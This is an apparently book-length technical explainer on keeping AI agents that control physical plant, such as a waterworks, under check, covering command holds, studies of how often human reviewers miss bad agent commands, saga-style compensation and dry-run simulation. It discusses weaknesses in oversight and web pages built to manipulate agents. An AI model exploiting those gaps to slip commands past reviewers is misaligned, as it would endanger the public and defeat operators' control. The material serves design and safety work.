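Spacecraft controllers have much longer cancellation windows, because they often send commands well before the spacecraft should carry them out. ECSS (2016), the European standard for spacecraft commands, includes a time-based scheduling service, in which the spacecraft stores commands and releases each at its set time. Controllers can delete a command until it is released. *Normal MTL maintenance* (Manganelli, 2010), a procedure for the Herschel space telescope, covers deleting individual commands from the on-board timeline or all commands in a given period.

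If a command is due at 14:00 but the last radio contact ends at 11:00, the abort window closes shortly before 11:00. The state of the scheduling software can also limit cancellation. When Herschel's scheduler was stopped, it accepted only requests to start it, report its status or reset the schedule, so controllers had to start it before they could remove one command and keep the rest.

ESA's *On the Use of the Herschel/Planck Mission Time Line* (2003) includes a requirement that controllers be able to block a chosen group of commands, for instance by sub-schedule identifier, while the rest of the timeline keeps running. This would also be useful on the ground. If the waterworks gave the valve, pump and chlorine commands a common identifier, a single stop request could block all three.

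IEC 61850 has a similar feature, the time-activated operate, although not all devices support it. An agent could use it to schedule a breaker operation for planned work at 2 a.m. and give the operators all evening to cancel it. Such a delay would be too long when responding to a leak, and even a planned command may be wrong by the time it runs if someone has since closed a valve or switched off a pump.

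### Holding an agent's command

Agent software can hold actions in much the same way. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists four possibilities: the action takes effect at once, after a fixed time, after a time that depends on some measurement, or when another party acknowledges it. For machines, the most important difference is between a fixed delay and a required acknowledgment, because if nobody responds, the command goes ahead after a fixed delay but not when it needs an acknowledgment.

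In *Right to History* (2026), every agent action passes through a supervising program called a kernel, which can hold the action for a person's approval. If the person approves, the kernel checks the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. If the person doesn't respond in time, the kernel treats the action as rejected. A waterworks would also need to repeat the physical checks, such as whether the pump is still ready.

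The safer default depends on the command. If a water main bursts at 3 a.m. while the operator is away from the desk, waiting for approval leaves the street flooding, so it makes sense to close the valve after a fixed delay unless someone cancels the command. For an unusually large chlorine dose, it is better to wait until someone approves it.

### How long to hold a command

The best length for a fixed delay depends on what waiting costs and what it prevents. Let c be the cost of each second of delay, p the share of commands that are wrong, and L the loss if a wrong command goes ahead. Let F(w) be the chance that somebody notices an error and stops the command within w seconds. The expected cost per command is then:

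expected cost = cw + pL(1 − F(w))

The first term is the cost of delaying every command, right or wrong. The second is the expected loss from errors that nobody stops in time. The window should be lengthened until the expected loss prevented by one more second equals the cost of that second, or pL × F′(w) = c.

To get a number, suppose that the time to catch an error follows an exponential distribution with mean T, so that F(w) = 1 − e^(−w/T). Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives c = (pL/T) × e^(−w/T), and therefore:

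best w = T ln(pL/(cT))

If this is negative, the best hold is zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 10 seconds, p is 0.01, L is 10,000 and c is 1. With no hold, the expected cost is pL, or 100. The best hold is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 seconds, which catches 90 per cent of the errors and reduces the expected cost to about 33. Small changes in length around this value make little difference. The waterworks' 30-second hold would raise the expected cost only to about 35, compared with 47 for a 10-second hold and 60 for a 60-second hold.

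The same formula shows when to skip the hold. If the leak is flooding a street and c is 20 instead of 1, cT is 200, which is more than pL, so the valve should close at once. With c at 1, any command whose loss would be under 1,000 should also run without a hold. A single hold for every command, like the one at the waterworks, is therefore too long for some and too short for others. The hardest figure to obtain is p, because a utility would need a long record of the agent's commands to estimate how often they are wrong.

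The exponential curve also implies that someone could catch an error in the first second. At the waterworks, displaying a wrong command and carrying out a stop request together take 11 seconds. If T covers only the operator's decision, the best hold increases by 11 seconds to about 34, and the expected cost rises to 44. A hold shorter than 11 seconds would be worse than none, because it would delay every command and catch no errors.

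### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that somebody will catch every error if the hold is long enough, but recent studies of people supervising AI agents suggest otherwise. These studies mostly involve programming or office tasks, and none tested plant operators, who are trained on their equipment and have alarms. An operator who approves an agent's commands all day may still have some of the same problems.

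The largest study found the lowest detection rate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts. The testers may also have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code.

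Real users of the same product reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the low rate is not in itself a failure, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional proposal that they can judge as a whole. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

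A reviewer's judgment depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. One request was to send a report to an approved auditor, which looked harmless unless the reviewer knew that an earlier step had filled the report with data the user had said not to share. Closing a valve can look just as harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent has already closed the only other main into the district.

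When the volunteers saw a short description of the action, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. An interface that combined the same facts into a statement of the consequence reduced it to 24 per cent, although the difference between 33 and 24 per cent could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is far more than an operator would normally see and probably kept the volunteers alert.

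The extra information also took time to read. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 39 seconds with the log and 33 seconds with the consequence statement. The waterworks' 30-second hold would have run out before more than half of the decisions made with the extra information.

Reviewers also tend not to know when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks in which they resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, so catching a subtle error may take far longer than a valve command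 can reasonably be held.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that a visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an operator who has just dealt with a bad command reviews the next command better than the one after it.

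Better displays do not reliably solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new interface for checking an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

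Setting rules in advance to reduce the reviewer's work gave worse protection than case-by-case approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who first wrote standing rules let through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 40 per cent for people who approved each action separately. This was mainly because the rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. A waterworks could avoid this by having its engineers write firm limits, such as a maximum chlorine dose, that nobody can override during a shift.

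*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate their users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. Stopping a web purchase is nearly always safe, but an operator who stopped the waterworks agent at every surprise would sometimes leave a leak running. The supervisors in the study also concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

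### The window with fallible reviewers

The window calculation can allow for errors that nobody would ever catch. If q is the share of errors that somebody would catch given unlimited time, then F(w) = q(1 − e^(−w/T)), and the best hold becomes T ln(qpL/(cT)). The table keeps the earlier invented figures and takes q from the studies. The table is only an illustration, because the studies measured different tasks.

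| Share of errors caught (q) | Best hold | Expected cost (100 with no hold) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 23 s | 33 |
| 76 per cent, as with Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement | 20 s | 54 |
| 39 per cent, as for Dissanayake and colleagues' hidden defects | 14 s | 84 |
| 14 per cent, as for Anthropic's testers | 3 s | 99 |

With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the hold has almost no value. Even the 76 per cent row is optimistic, because it is based on people catching errors in 10 seconds on average. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 33 seconds, which gives a mean of about 48 if the times follow an exponential distribution. With T at 48 seconds, the best hold is 22 seconds, and it reduces the expected cost only from 100 to 94. Showing operators better information sooner is therefore likely to help more than lengthening the hold.

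A program could do some of the reviewing instead. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its study and did not get worse over a long session. The danger was apparent from those commands themselves, but an instruction to close valve 17 looks the same whether or not it is the right valve. To catch that mistake, a program would have to compare the command with the map and with pressure readings from either side of the leak, and obtain both independently of the agent.

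## Sagas and physical compensation

Two-phase commit and holds both keep equipment locked, which is impractical for a job that takes hours. If repairing the leaking main takes six hours and the agent treats the whole repair as one transaction, the valve, pump and doser stay locked throughout, and a fire crew that needs more water has to break the lock. The agent can instead complete one step, release the equipment and move on. If a later step fails, it compensates for the earlier ones.

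Sagas also suit agents because an agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last, whereas two-phase commit needs a full list of participants before it starts. A completed step is better evidence that a machine can do its part than a vote to commit, and no controller has to wait for a decision that may never arrive if a link breaks. The drawback is that some machines will have moved before anyone knows whether the job can succeed.

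### The guarantee

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed this approach for long database transactions, such as processing an insurance claim. A long transaction locks many records for hours. This delays shorter transactions and causes deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other's locks. According to an analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

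Their solution is to split the long transaction into a saga, a sequence of short transactions T1 to Tn. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

T1, T2, ..., Tn

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1 (for some j from 0 to n − 1)

Either the saga completes, or the system compensates for every completed step in reverse order. If the third of four steps fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. The last step needs no compensation if the saga ends as soon as that step succeeds.

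The failed step does not appear in the second sequence, because an aborted database transaction has no effect. But a machine can fail halfway through a step. If the main valve jams at 40 per cent open, the waterworks also needs a compensation for the failed step, and that compensation has to work from any valve position.

Compensation does not have to restore the state that existed before the saga, and often it should not. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a saga adds one. Before the saga fails, other customers book four more seats, bringing the total to 85. Resetting the total to 80 would drop their bookings from the count, so the compensation subtracts one and leaves 84.

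Compensating for a change to a machine setting is less simple. Suppose the agent raises the chlorine target from 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams per litre, and an operator later changes it to 1.3. Restoring 1.0 would erase the operator's change, and subtracting the agent's 0.2 would give 1.1, which nobody chose. If the operator picked 1.3 after checking the water, the right compensation is to leave the setting alone.

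The guarantee also lets other programs read the state of a half-finished saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga that withdraws money in its first step and deposits it in its third. An audit between the two would find money missing, so they suggest recording the money in the database as funds in transit. At the waterworks, a pressure-control program might react to the closed main by opening a valve from the next district. If the agent then reopened the main, the pressure could rise too high. A shared record that the main is closed temporarily and that dosed water is on its way would let other programs account for this.

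### Going back or going on

After a failure, the system can compensate for the completed steps (backward recovery) or run the missing ones (forward recovery). Suppose a saga has completed steps T1 and T2 and aborts halfway through T3. For backward recovery, the system uses its log to undo the unfinished T3, then runs the compensating steps C2 and C1.

Forward recovery restarts the program from a saved state, called a save-point. If the system took a save-point after T2 and crashes during T4, it undoes T4, runs C3 to compensate for T3, and restarts from T3. With a save-point before every step, it never has to compensate for a completed step after a crash. This pure forward recovery works only if every step succeeds after enough retries, as in a program that calculates interest on all of a bank's accounts.

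Suppose the waterworks software crashes after closing the main and starting the pump. Recovery can either continue by starting the doser or go back by reopening the main, which lets the leak resume. Continuing is better if the doser works, but if it is broken, the district needs its old supply back.

A saga's recovery instructions have to survive a crash. An ordinary transaction needs only the old values in the log, but a saga also needs the code for its remaining steps or its compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing that code in the database, and they allow the system to add each compensation just before the matching step commits. This helps an agent that may not have chosen its later steps yet. Before closing a valve, the agent's software can store the exact command to reopen it. A conventional program can then carry out the recovery even if the language model is unavailable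 or no longer has a record of the job.

### Where to put the irreversible step

Some steps have no compensation. In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues presented a model that mixes compensatable and non-compensatable steps in one transaction. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes compensatable steps from retriable ones, which the system can repeat until they succeed. A saga may contain a pivot step between the compensatable and retriable steps. The pivot cannot be compensated and may fail permanently, but once it succeeds, the saga can only go forward.

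These definitions imply an order. The compensatable steps come first, starting with those most likely to fail, so that a failure leaves little to repair. The pivot comes next, and only retriable steps may follow it. If a step after the pivot could fail permanently, the saga might be unable to finish or go back. For the same reason, a saga cannot safely run two pivots in sequence. If both devices support it, the designer could combine the two pivots in a two-phase commit, although the failed pump link showed that this does not guarantee both machines will move.

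At the waterworks, the saga could look like this:

| Step | Compensation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the standby pump, returning the water to its source | Stop the pump | None |
| 2. Close the main valve | Reopen the valve | Before the district runs short of water |
| 3. Start the doser and send the pumped water to the district | Stop the doser, and divert or flush the dosed water | 20 minutes, when it reaches the first customer |
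| 4. Tell customers that their supply has changed | None needed: resend until delivered | None |

The agent starts the pump first because the pump may well fail and is easy to stop. If the motor is too hot, the agent finds out before touching the valve. If the agent finds in step 3 that the doser is broken, the compensations reopen the main and then stop the pump, so the leak resumes but the district has water.

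This caution takes time. Suppose the pump needs 30 seconds to reach a steady flow. With the usual 30-second hold on each command, the pump is ready at 60 seconds, the valve is shut at 150, and dosed water enters the pipe at 180. If the agent had issued all the commands at once, the valve would have shut at 90 seconds, so the main leaks for a minute longer under the saga. The district also has no supply for 30 seconds after the valve shuts. The agent could avoid this gap by starting step 3 before step 2, but then some of the dosed water would escape through the leak, and the dosing would be harder to reverse if the valve jammed.

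Dosing does not fit neatly into the database categories because it is compensatable for 20 minutes and then becomes the pivot without any further command. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each agent action a reversibility class, and counts an action as irreversible if compensation does not exist or would cost too much. The dosing action's class would have to change while the water travels, and could also change for other reasons, such as a crew taking the only diversion valve out of service.

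Once customers have drunk the water, the utility can only warn them and supply clean water. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention similar follow-ups, such as a second letter explaining a mistaken first one. Step 4, which tells customers about the new supply, comes late in the saga partly because the agent would have to send them a correction if it then diverted the water.

### Compensations that come too late or fail

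A compensation has to meet a deadline, just as a stop request does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the doser adds ten times the right amount of chlorine, and the overdosed water takes 20 minutes to reach a valve further along the pipe. An analyser detects the overdose after 4 minutes, and an operator takes 3 minutes to confirm it. A crew then needs 9 minutes to reach the valve and 2 minutes to close it. The crew therefore closes the valve after 18 minutes, 2 minutes before the water arrives. If traffic delays the crew by 5 minutes, overdosed water flows past the valve towards customers for 3 minutes.

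A remotely operated valve that closes in a minute would reduce the total to about 8 minutes, which would help much more than a faster operator. The utility should also check whether its 30-second hold applies to compensating commands. The hold matters little here, but it could use up most of the time available to reverse a faster process. An exemption would give a faulty agent a way around the hold, so the controller should exempt only commands that match a step in the saga's log.

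Running compensations in strict reverse order may also take too long. If flushing the pipe takes 15 minutes, the main stays closed for at least that long. Garcia-Molina and Salem's version for parallel processes requires reverse order only within each process and between a process and those it has started. The waterworks might therefore flush the pipe and reopen the main at the same time. But reopening the main could push the overdosed water into other streets, so an engineer has to work out a safe order from the layout of the pipes.

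Sometimes compensation fails. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider a bug in a compensating transaction that leaves the system unable to abort or complete the saga. They suggest preparing alternative code, or having a programmer fix the bug while the saga waits. Waiting does little harm in their setting because the saga holds no locks. But at the waterworks, the dosed water keeps flowing towards customers while somebody repairs the jammed diversion valve.

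The same fault may also stop both a step and its compensation. Suppose a valve fails to respond to one command in 100. If the failures were independent, closing and reopening would both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if the cause is a broken network link or a dead motor, the reopening command will almost certainly fail too. A useful backup therefore uses different equipment, such as a hydrant that a crew can open by hand. It should be ready before the saga starts, because there may be no time to arrange it afterwards.

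### Early tests in smart homes

Researchers applied these ideas to household devices before language-model agents became common. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed 182 smart-home apps and found that 99 could have unintended effects when a device or the app itself failed. Often the app's record no longer matched the device's actual state. One security app sent a command to sound the alarm and then recorded the alarm as active. If radio interference blocked the command, the alarm stayed silent, and the app did nothing when the sensors detected the intruder again because it had already recorded the alarm as active.

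The Relacs system rolls back the app's records but never the devices, because somebody may already have seen a device's new state and some actions, such as dispensing water, cannot be reversed. The developer specifies how recent the sensor readings must be and, for each group of commands, whether all, any or none must succeed before the new record becomes final. Relacs first runs the app's logic without operating any devices, then sends the commands. If too few devices acknowledge them in time, it restores the old record and runs a failure routine, which might alert the user.

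Sengupta and colleagues tested ten apps with simulated devices, using delays measured on real ones. A door lock took 3.6 seconds on average to respond, and up to 9.8 seconds. When the researchers dropped sensor messages and commands, Relacs addressed the problems they had identified by restoring records, enforcing the order of commands or alerting the user. When nothing failed, the protected apps took 1.5 times as long on average as unprotected versions. Relacs can still record the wrong state if a device acts but its acknowledgement gets lost, such as listing a closed valve at the waterworks as open.

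*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach and rolled back the devices as well. Users mark each command in a routine as "must" or "best-effort". When somebody leaves home, for instance, locking the door is a "must" command and switching off a light is "best-effort". If a "must" command fails, SafeHome aborts the routine and returns the devices to their earlier states. It does not roll back a device that another routine has used since, which would also protect the operator's chlorine setting.

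SafeHome cannot take back the water from a sprinkler or the noise of an alarm. It can only switch the device off or run an undo routine written by the user.

Ahsan and colleagues tested SafeHome in an emulated home where a quarter of the devices failed at random, comparing several rules for how far routines may overlap. The most permissive rule that still guaranteed a consistent final state caused more routines to abort, but SafeHome had to undo the smallest share of their commands because it detected the problem sooner. Under this rule, the typical routine took up to 23 per cent longer than when the system ran commands as they arrived. The waterworks could similarly reduce its repairs by checking the doser again just before closing the valve instead of waiting for step 3 to fail.

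### Who supplies the compensating action

An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, and somebody has to determine which tool reverses which. SagaLLM, Chang and Geng's 2025 framework, leaves this to a language model. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates compensating actions while building the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. The model can therefore make the same mistake in the plan and in the compensating actions. If it confuses valves 12 and 17, it may send both the close and reopen commands to the wrong valve.

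In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) moved most of the recovery into a conventional program. RAC logs every tool call and retries a call after an error that may be temporary. If the retry fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that also fails, it compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order.

RAC looks for a compensating tool first in the developer's settings, then in an annotation in the original tool's Model Context Protocol definition. The annotation for a flight-booking tool, for example, names the cancellation tool. If RAC finds neither, it asks the language model. The developer's settings are probably the best source for a waterworks, since its engineers know the equipment and can write each compensation once. In most of Perera and colleagues' tests, however, RAC relied on the language model.

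The experiment compared RAC with SagaLLM and two ordinary agents, one of which had extra instructions about recovering from failures. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded on tasks with failures that the description did not mention.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
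| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is the clearest test of a saga, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model, none of the four systems completed the flight task in any of three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute these failures to hallucinations. Three runs are too few for a reliable ranking, and newer models may do better. SagaLLM's results come from a modified version, because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to run it. On easier customer-service tasks, SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases.

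In another run of the task with permanent breakdowns, the researchers removed the limits on SagaLLM. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but a valve that takes 60 seconds to reopen would need more than 23 days to carry out that many compensations. A physical saga therefore needs a limit, enforced outside the agent, on how often it may compensate and retry.

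RAC also assumes that a tool had no side effects if it cannot find a compensating tool, which would be risky at a waterworks. Perera and colleagues chose this default so that errors would not block harmless tools that have no inverse, such as one that prints text to a screen. But a doser may also have no inverse, and RAC would then leave it out of the rollback. For tools that move machines, it is safer for the software to refuse any command without a declared compensation, unless an engineer has marked it as a pivot.

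The search for alternative tools is also risky. If valve 12 does not respond, a language model might suggest valve 17, which could cut off a hospital. RAC also always rolls back everything, so if the doser broke, it would reopen the main and stop the pump, even if a technician could have added the chlorine by hand.

A tool's description could include more than the name of its inverse. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the protocol's existing hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they don't directly state who may restore the earlier state, what this costs or how long it remains possible. For the waterworks doser, the description might name the diversion valve, require an operator's approval and set a limit of 20 minutes from the start of dosing. The software could then check before dosing whether the valve works and whether a crew is close enough to use it.

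After a saga has compensated, its log should show what remains unresolved. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a task to end as failed or cancelled, but counts it as fulfilled only when there is accepted evidence of the outcome and no obligations are outstanding. If the waterworks has diverted the overdosed water but not yet tested it, the log should not record the incident as settled.

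Few agent systems offer any of this so far. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, or about 6 per cent, exposed any rollback mechanism, while 127 dealt with updating stored information. The count of 27 combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a partly completed workflow, and reversing effects in the outside world, which the paper reports is rarer still. The paper describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, but it suggests that a waterworks would have to write most of its compensations itself.

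## Dry runs before live commands

A dry run can reveal an error before any machine has moved. The agent can then look for another plan, and nobody has to compensate for the error by flushing a pipe or reopening a valve.

A dry run can also catch mistakes that get past a vote or a select message, such as closing valve 17 instead of valve 12. A simulation of the pipes would show that the leak continues and the hospital behind valve 17 loses its water. An operator who sees that result does not have to work out the consequence from a valve number during a 30-second hold.

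### Five levels of dry run

| Dry run | What it exercises | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Command check | The command's form, limits and preconditions | The equipment would accept the command now |
| Simulation | The whole plan, on a mathematical model of the plant | The plan works from the assumed starting state, if the plant behaves like the model |
| Digital twin | The whole plan, on a model kept in step with the plant | The plan works from the latest measured state, if the plant behaves like the model |
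| Controller test | The real controllers, connected to a simulated plant | The controllers' programs carry out the plan correctly and on time |
| Live trial | The real machines, slowly or over a small range | The plant responded as expected, as far as the trial went |

A command check takes a fraction of a second, so the waterworks can run one on every command. It would reject a nonexistent valve number or a chlorine dose above the maximum, but it tests each command separately. If the agent plans to close the main two minutes before starting the pump, both commands may pass even though the plan leaves the district without water.

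A simulation catches that mistake because it follows the plan through time. Engineers can also rerun it with a fault added, such as a pump that stops halfway. The result depends on the starting values. If somebody entered a tank level of 3 metres this morning, the simulation will start from 3 metres even if the level has since changed.

A digital twin takes these values from the plant's sensors. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) define three kinds of model by their automatic data flow. A digital model has none, a digital shadow receives data from the plant, and a digital twin both receives data from the plant and sends data back. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also treats two-way interaction as a key element, though engineers often use the term more loosely. For a dry run, the flow from the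 plant to the model matters most.

In a controller test, usually called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real controller to a computer that supplies simulated sensor readings and receives the controller's outputs. This can expose details that a simulation of the pipes leaves out. For example, the simulation might assume that the valve starts to close at once, when the controller holds the command for 30 seconds. Engineers normally use a spare controller and repeat the test whenever its program changes, not for every command.

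A live trial is only partly a dry run, because it produces a little of the real effect. The waterworks could close valve 12 by a tenth and watch its position sensor, or run the pump with the water returning to its source. No other level tests the actual motor and pipes. However, many valves barely reduce the flow until they are nearly shut, so a small movement may show that the valve works but not that it is the right one.

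The levels also differ in how easily engineers can repeat a test. Wang and colleagues list software simulations as easy to reset and replay exactly, hardware-in-the-loop tests as only partly resettable, and physical sites as usually impossible to reset. They warn that having a saved digital state does not mean the plant can return to it.

### Propose, simulate, validate and retry

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, made the dry run part of the agent's decision loop:

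1. A monitoring program detects a reading outside its limits.
2. A language model proposes an action.
3. A simulation runs the proposed action.
4. A validator checks the result against rules, and either accepts it or lists the violations.
5. After a rejection, the software adds the violations to a new prompt and the language model tries again.

If no proposal passes within a set number of attempts, the design hands control to a conservative policy or a human operator.

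The researchers tested the loop on two tasks. In the first, a language model had to plan a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a state machine, which is a list of operating states and the permitted moves between them. They used 20 random state machines of each size, up to 25 states and 300 moves, and let the model retry up to five times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time. GPT-4o's first attempt was valid 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the state machine. A small Llama model found a valid route through only 30 per cent of the largest state machines. After a rejection, the models often proposed a route they had already tried.

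The simulation in this task only compared each move with the list, so it was closer to a command check than to a test of a plant. A conventional search program would also have found the shortest route every time.

The second task used two small, real laboratory heaters, which had to keep a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. The language model set the power of both heaters for 30 seconds at a time. The baseline was a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, which adjusts its output according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, compared with 0.76 for the PID controller. On simulated heaters, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar, but the PID controller did better in both settings and needed no retries. They think the language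 model would probably supervise or advise, and that PID control is still best where time is short.

The heater task also showed why a separate program should do the simulating. The researchers compared the language model's temperature predictions with a proper calculation. Between 3 and 30 seconds, the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees, but the calculated rise was about half a degree. Some of the model's working left out heat losses, and some covered the whole period in a single step.

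When the retries ran out in the tests, the software kept the last route in the planning task and applied the best available setting in the heater task, instead of using the fallback described in the design. That does little harm with heaters limited to 0.3 watts, but at a waterworks, a plan could go ahead after failing every dry run.

Readings from the real heaters also kept changing while the language model worked. The model took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action for them, compared with 12 seconds for the simulated heaters, which the researchers paused during planning. Vyas and Mercangöz say it took longer because the real heaters stayed on, so new readings no longer matched the expected state and led to more retries.

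The system in the later study by Vyas and colleagues handles failure more safely. Conventional software checks each simulated result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits, and if no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. The tests used simulations of a mixing plant and a chemical reactor, with faults such as a worn pump or a stuck cooling valve.

| Language model | Mixing plant: successful runs | Reactor: successful runs | Average time per run |
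|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 | 28 of 30 | 33 s and 52 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 | 23 of 30 | 41 s and 43 s |

When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, needing about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and never after a rejection. Runs that ended in the fallback count as failures here, even if the reactor stayed safe. Both language models are well behind today's best, but the results suggest that retrying helps only if the model can use the feedback.

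### The Perseverance drives

In December 2025, engineers rehearsed a plan from the language model Claude on Earth, then ran it on the Perseverance rover on Mars. They had given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. According to NASA JPL, Claude analysed orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then built a route from ten-metre segments, and reviewed and revised the draft. Anthropic reports that Claude also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which the rover team uses, so the engineers could test the actual commands as well as the route.

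The simulation of more than 500,000 variables seems to have covered two of the levels in the table. NASA JPL says it was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a command check. Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, which is a simulation of the plan.

The engineers then made minor changes. They divided the route into more precise steps where it ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly. NASA JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but according to Anthropic, Claude had not seen these ground-level images. Anthropic credits the change to the engineers' review, not the simulation. A simulation based only on the orbital images would not have shown the ripples any more clearly than those images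 did.

Perseverance completed both drives, and the second took two and a half hours. Its onboard navigation steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the rover did not follow the planned line exactly. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation that the rover's planners use to understand why it chose one path over the alternatives. The dry run therefore tested the waypoints and commands, while the rover worked out its exact path from camera images as it drove.

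Two successful drives are good evidence that the whole procedure can work. They provide little evidence of how much each check contributed, because nobody ran the unrevised plan on Mars to see whether the rover would get stuck.

### Why signal delay makes a dry run more valuable

The Spirit rover drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. A stop command from Earth would arrive too late to prevent this kind of mistake, so engineers have to find it before they send the drive commands.

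The earlier formula for the length of a hold can also put a value on a dry run. With the same invented figures, wrong commands cost an average of 100 per command if no stop request can arrive in time. Suppose a dry run takes 20 seconds, at a cost of 1 per second, and catches 60 per cent of those errors. It then saves an average of 60 per command and costs 20.

At the waterworks, a 23-second hold with perfect reviewers already catches 90 per cent of the errors. The remaining expected loss is 10, so the dry run would save only 6, which does not justify another 20 seconds of delay. With reviewers who miss most errors, the saving rises back towards 60. In either case, the waterworks can avoid the extra delay by running the simulation during the hold, provided it finishes while the command can still be cancelled.

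### When the simulation differs from the plant

A plan can pass a dry run and still fail because the real machine or its surroundings differ from the simulated ones. This happened in April 2023 to a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace. ispace (2023) found that the lander's measured altitude rose sharply when it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The onboard software classified the correct reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the sensor. The lander estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then probably fell to the surface.

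The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after its critical design review, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The software feature that caused the failure was meant to guard against faulty altitude readings. A dry run that included the cliff on the new route would probably have exposed the problem.

Smaller differences are unavoidable. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists causes including friction, wear, falling battery voltage, flexible parts and turbulent flow. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, adds imperfect sensor calibration. At the waterworks, a worn pump may deliver less than its rated flow, or a valve that the map shows as open may be half shut. The agent can also introduce errors. If it tells the simulation that the leak is next to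 valve 17, closing valve 17 will pass even if the leak is elsewhere. The simulation, like an automatic reviewer, therefore needs its own pressure readings.

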